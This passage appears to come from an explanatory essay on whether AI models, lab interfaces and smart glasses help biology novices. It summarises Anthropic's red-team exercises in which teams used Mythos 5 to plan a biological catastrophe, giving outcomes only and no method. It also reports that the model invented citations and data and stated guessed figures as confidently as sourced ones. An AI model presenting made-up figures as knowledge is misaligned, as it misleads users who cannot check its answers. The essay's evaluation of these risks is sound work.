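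When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better than the generalists. The graders still couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the strongest generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage came from noticing technical details, such as a conflict between parts of a plan that the model hadn't flagged.

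Together, the two exercises suggest that biologists can do good work outside their specialty when they have a strong model and a skilled operator. Every biologist had an operator and every team had the model, so the exercises don't show how much the operator contributed or how well the teams would have done without the model. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion in September thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

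In one exercise, Anthropic had five teams use Mythos 5 to plan a biological catastrophe. Each team included a biologist, a person with operational experience and a heavy user of language models. Every plan had at least one critical gap. Poor prompting is unlikely to explain all the gaps, since every team had someone who knew how to prompt.

Skill still made a difference in Anthropic's chemistry tests. Seven chemists with Mythos 5 did significantly better than three with only the internet, and the model helped more when users had more scientific expertise and when elicitation was better. If the same is true in biology, a better model may help novices but help experts even more.

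### Sources and guesses

Links to sources could reduce distrust among people who want to see the evidence behind an answer. They could also help readers who understand the source catch wrong answers. None of the biology trials has tested whether citations lead novices to accept more correct answers or reject more wrong ones.

Testers of Mythos 5 told Anthropic that its citations were more accurate than those of earlier models, but invented citations and data remained among its consistent failures. In chemistry, the model gave figures with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up. Testers could tell which was which only by recalculating the figures, which most novices can't do. Anthropic expects that better prompting and better software around the model could reduce invented citations. Software can fairly easily check whether a paper exists,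 but checking whether it supports the advice is harder.

A model can earn trust more directly by indicating when it lacks the information to answer. Mythos 5.1 still didn't always do this. Anthropic reported in September that some of the figures the model had given testers were guesses.

How much a user needs to check a model's answers depends on how often the model guesses. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100, and either guess wrongly or decline to answer on the other 30. The first guesses on 60 percent of those 30, so 18 of its 88 answers are wrong, or about a fifth. The second guesses on only 10 percent, so three of its 73 answers are wrong, or about 4 percent. A novice could safely believe nearly all of the second model's answers, but would still benefit from checking the first model's.

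Users can't easily tell whether they have a cautious model or one that guesses, because a guess may sound just like knowledge, so some distrust remains reasonable. A cautious model also has a drawback, since a novice who gets no answer may have no other source of help.

### Cameras and smart glasses

Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations, such as the YouTube videos their participants valued, may convey tacit knowledge better than text. They also suggest that novices might benefit from augmented reality, which displays instructions over what the wearer sees. Speaking to a model could also make it easier to ask follow-up questions. In interviews for *Beyond the Desk* (2026), scientists imagined a camera that would act as an extra pair of eyes while they were busy, and one wanted to ask questions without stopping to go to a computer. If working scientists find it inconvenient to type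 in the middle of an experiment, some novices may have asked fewer questions for the same reason.

*LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks less of the user. A researcher wears smart glasses that send short video clips to a model every five to ten seconds. The model compares the researcher's actions with a written protocol, shows the next step and warns of mistakes.

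To test existing models, the researchers recorded more than 200 videos of laboratory work, and experts marked the steps and errors in each. The researchers then asked four general models to write out the procedure shown in a video or identify what had gone wrong, and five experts scored the answers from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at describing the procedure, with 2.86. Leading models scored only about 2 at finding errors.

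Cong and colleagues trained their own model on laboratory videos. The largest version detected errors with more than 90 percent accuracy on videos held back from training, and outperformed GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But these test videos came from the same collections as the training videos, so the model might do worse in an unfamiliar laboratory.

The test with people is much less informative. The system recorded experts at work and then guided junior scientists through a cell-engineering procedure, in which they achieved an efficiency of over 80 percent. Cong and colleagues report no comparison group of junior scientists working without the glasses, and junior scientists have training that novices lack. Stanford, where several of the researchers work, lists the technology as a laboratory prototype.

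Other groups have built similar systems. *Agentic Lab* connects AI agents to an augmented-reality display for work with cells, and *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) uses mixed-reality goggles. Two of the goggle system's developers ran all the experiments in that study, so it can't show how well a beginner would manage.

A test at the Max Planck Institute of Biochemistry gives a better idea of which mistakes AI can detect on video. *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice* (Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann, 2025) describes an assistant built from Gemini 2.5 models for proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. A scientist recorded 28 experiments with 421 steps and deliberately made 70 mistakes. The assistant compared each video with the correct protocol.

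It found 74 percent of the mistakes, or about 52. But only 41 percent of its warnings were correct, which implies about 75 false alarms, nearly three per experiment. Skowronek and colleagues reasonably prefer a false alarm to a missed mistake, since a scientist can look at the warning and dismiss it. A novice might not know which warnings to dismiss, and could ruin the experiment by "correcting" a step that was already right. After enough false alarms, the novice might also start to ignore correct warnings.

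The assistant's overall accuracy was 77 percent. If each mistake affected a different step, an assistant that never gave a warning would have been right about 351 of the 421 steps, or 83 percent. Cong and colleagues' figure of more than 90 percent is similarly hard to interpret because they don't report false alarms alongside it.

The assistant caught 91 percent of omitted steps, but only 53 percent of errors in how the scientist carried out a step and 38 percent of changes in the order of steps. A novice could catch many omissions with a written checklist, but tacit knowledge matters more for carrying out a step properly. The assistant had trouble with quick movements, small differences in position and specialised equipment.

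The assistant did better at recording what experts know. Scientists filmed themselves carrying out ten procedures and explained what they were doing, and the assistant turned the videos into written protocols, which human raters scored 4.1 out of 5 on average. But Skowronek and colleagues tested the assistant only in their own laboratory and didn't measure whether the protocols helped beginners.

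Both sets of video tests used models from 2025, so current models would probably do better, but progress with images has been uneven. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on a virology test that includes photographs, compared with 22 percent for experts. In September, Anthropic reported 58 percent for Mythos 5.1 on an updated version of the test, which means the model still got about two in five questions wrong.

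Smart glasses might check hundreds of moments in a single session at the bench, so even a model that misread only 2 percent of them would make several mistakes. The camera gives the model many more chances to make an error like the imaginary red button at Los Alamos than a text chatbot would have, since the chatbot receives only the pictures that a user chooses to send.

### Separating the interface from the model

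None of these studies isolates the effect of the interface on beginners. Anthropic's agent comparison comes closest, but the agent had more tools and no human user, and the people in the trial were PhD-level biologists. The studies of glasses and video tested whether a system could recognise mistakes, but they did not compare beginners who used it with beginners who typed questions to the same model.

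Large trials with newer models have been slower to appear in biology than in some other fields. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of 157 participants, run for the UK AI Security Institute from September 2025 to January 2026. The participants had less than expert skill, but the tasks concerned computer security. Active Site doesn't seem to have published a successor to its eight-week trial. OpenAI promises evaluations and pilots with experts in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) but reports no uplift trial there.

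A trial could separate the effect of the model from that of the interface by giving each novice either an older or a newer model, through either a text chat or smart glasses. Suppose that with the older model, 60 percent of novices succeed using a text chat and 65 percent using glasses, while with the newer model, 70 percent succeed using a text chat and 85 percent using glasses. The glasses would add 5 points with the older model and 15 with the newer one, perhaps because the older model made too many errors interpreting the camera images. If a trial changed both the model and the interface at once, researchers would see a gain of 25 points but couldn't tell how much of it came from the glasses.

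Everyone in such a trial should also be able to watch YouTube. Otherwise, researchers might credit the glasses with showing participants a technique they could have learned from a free video.
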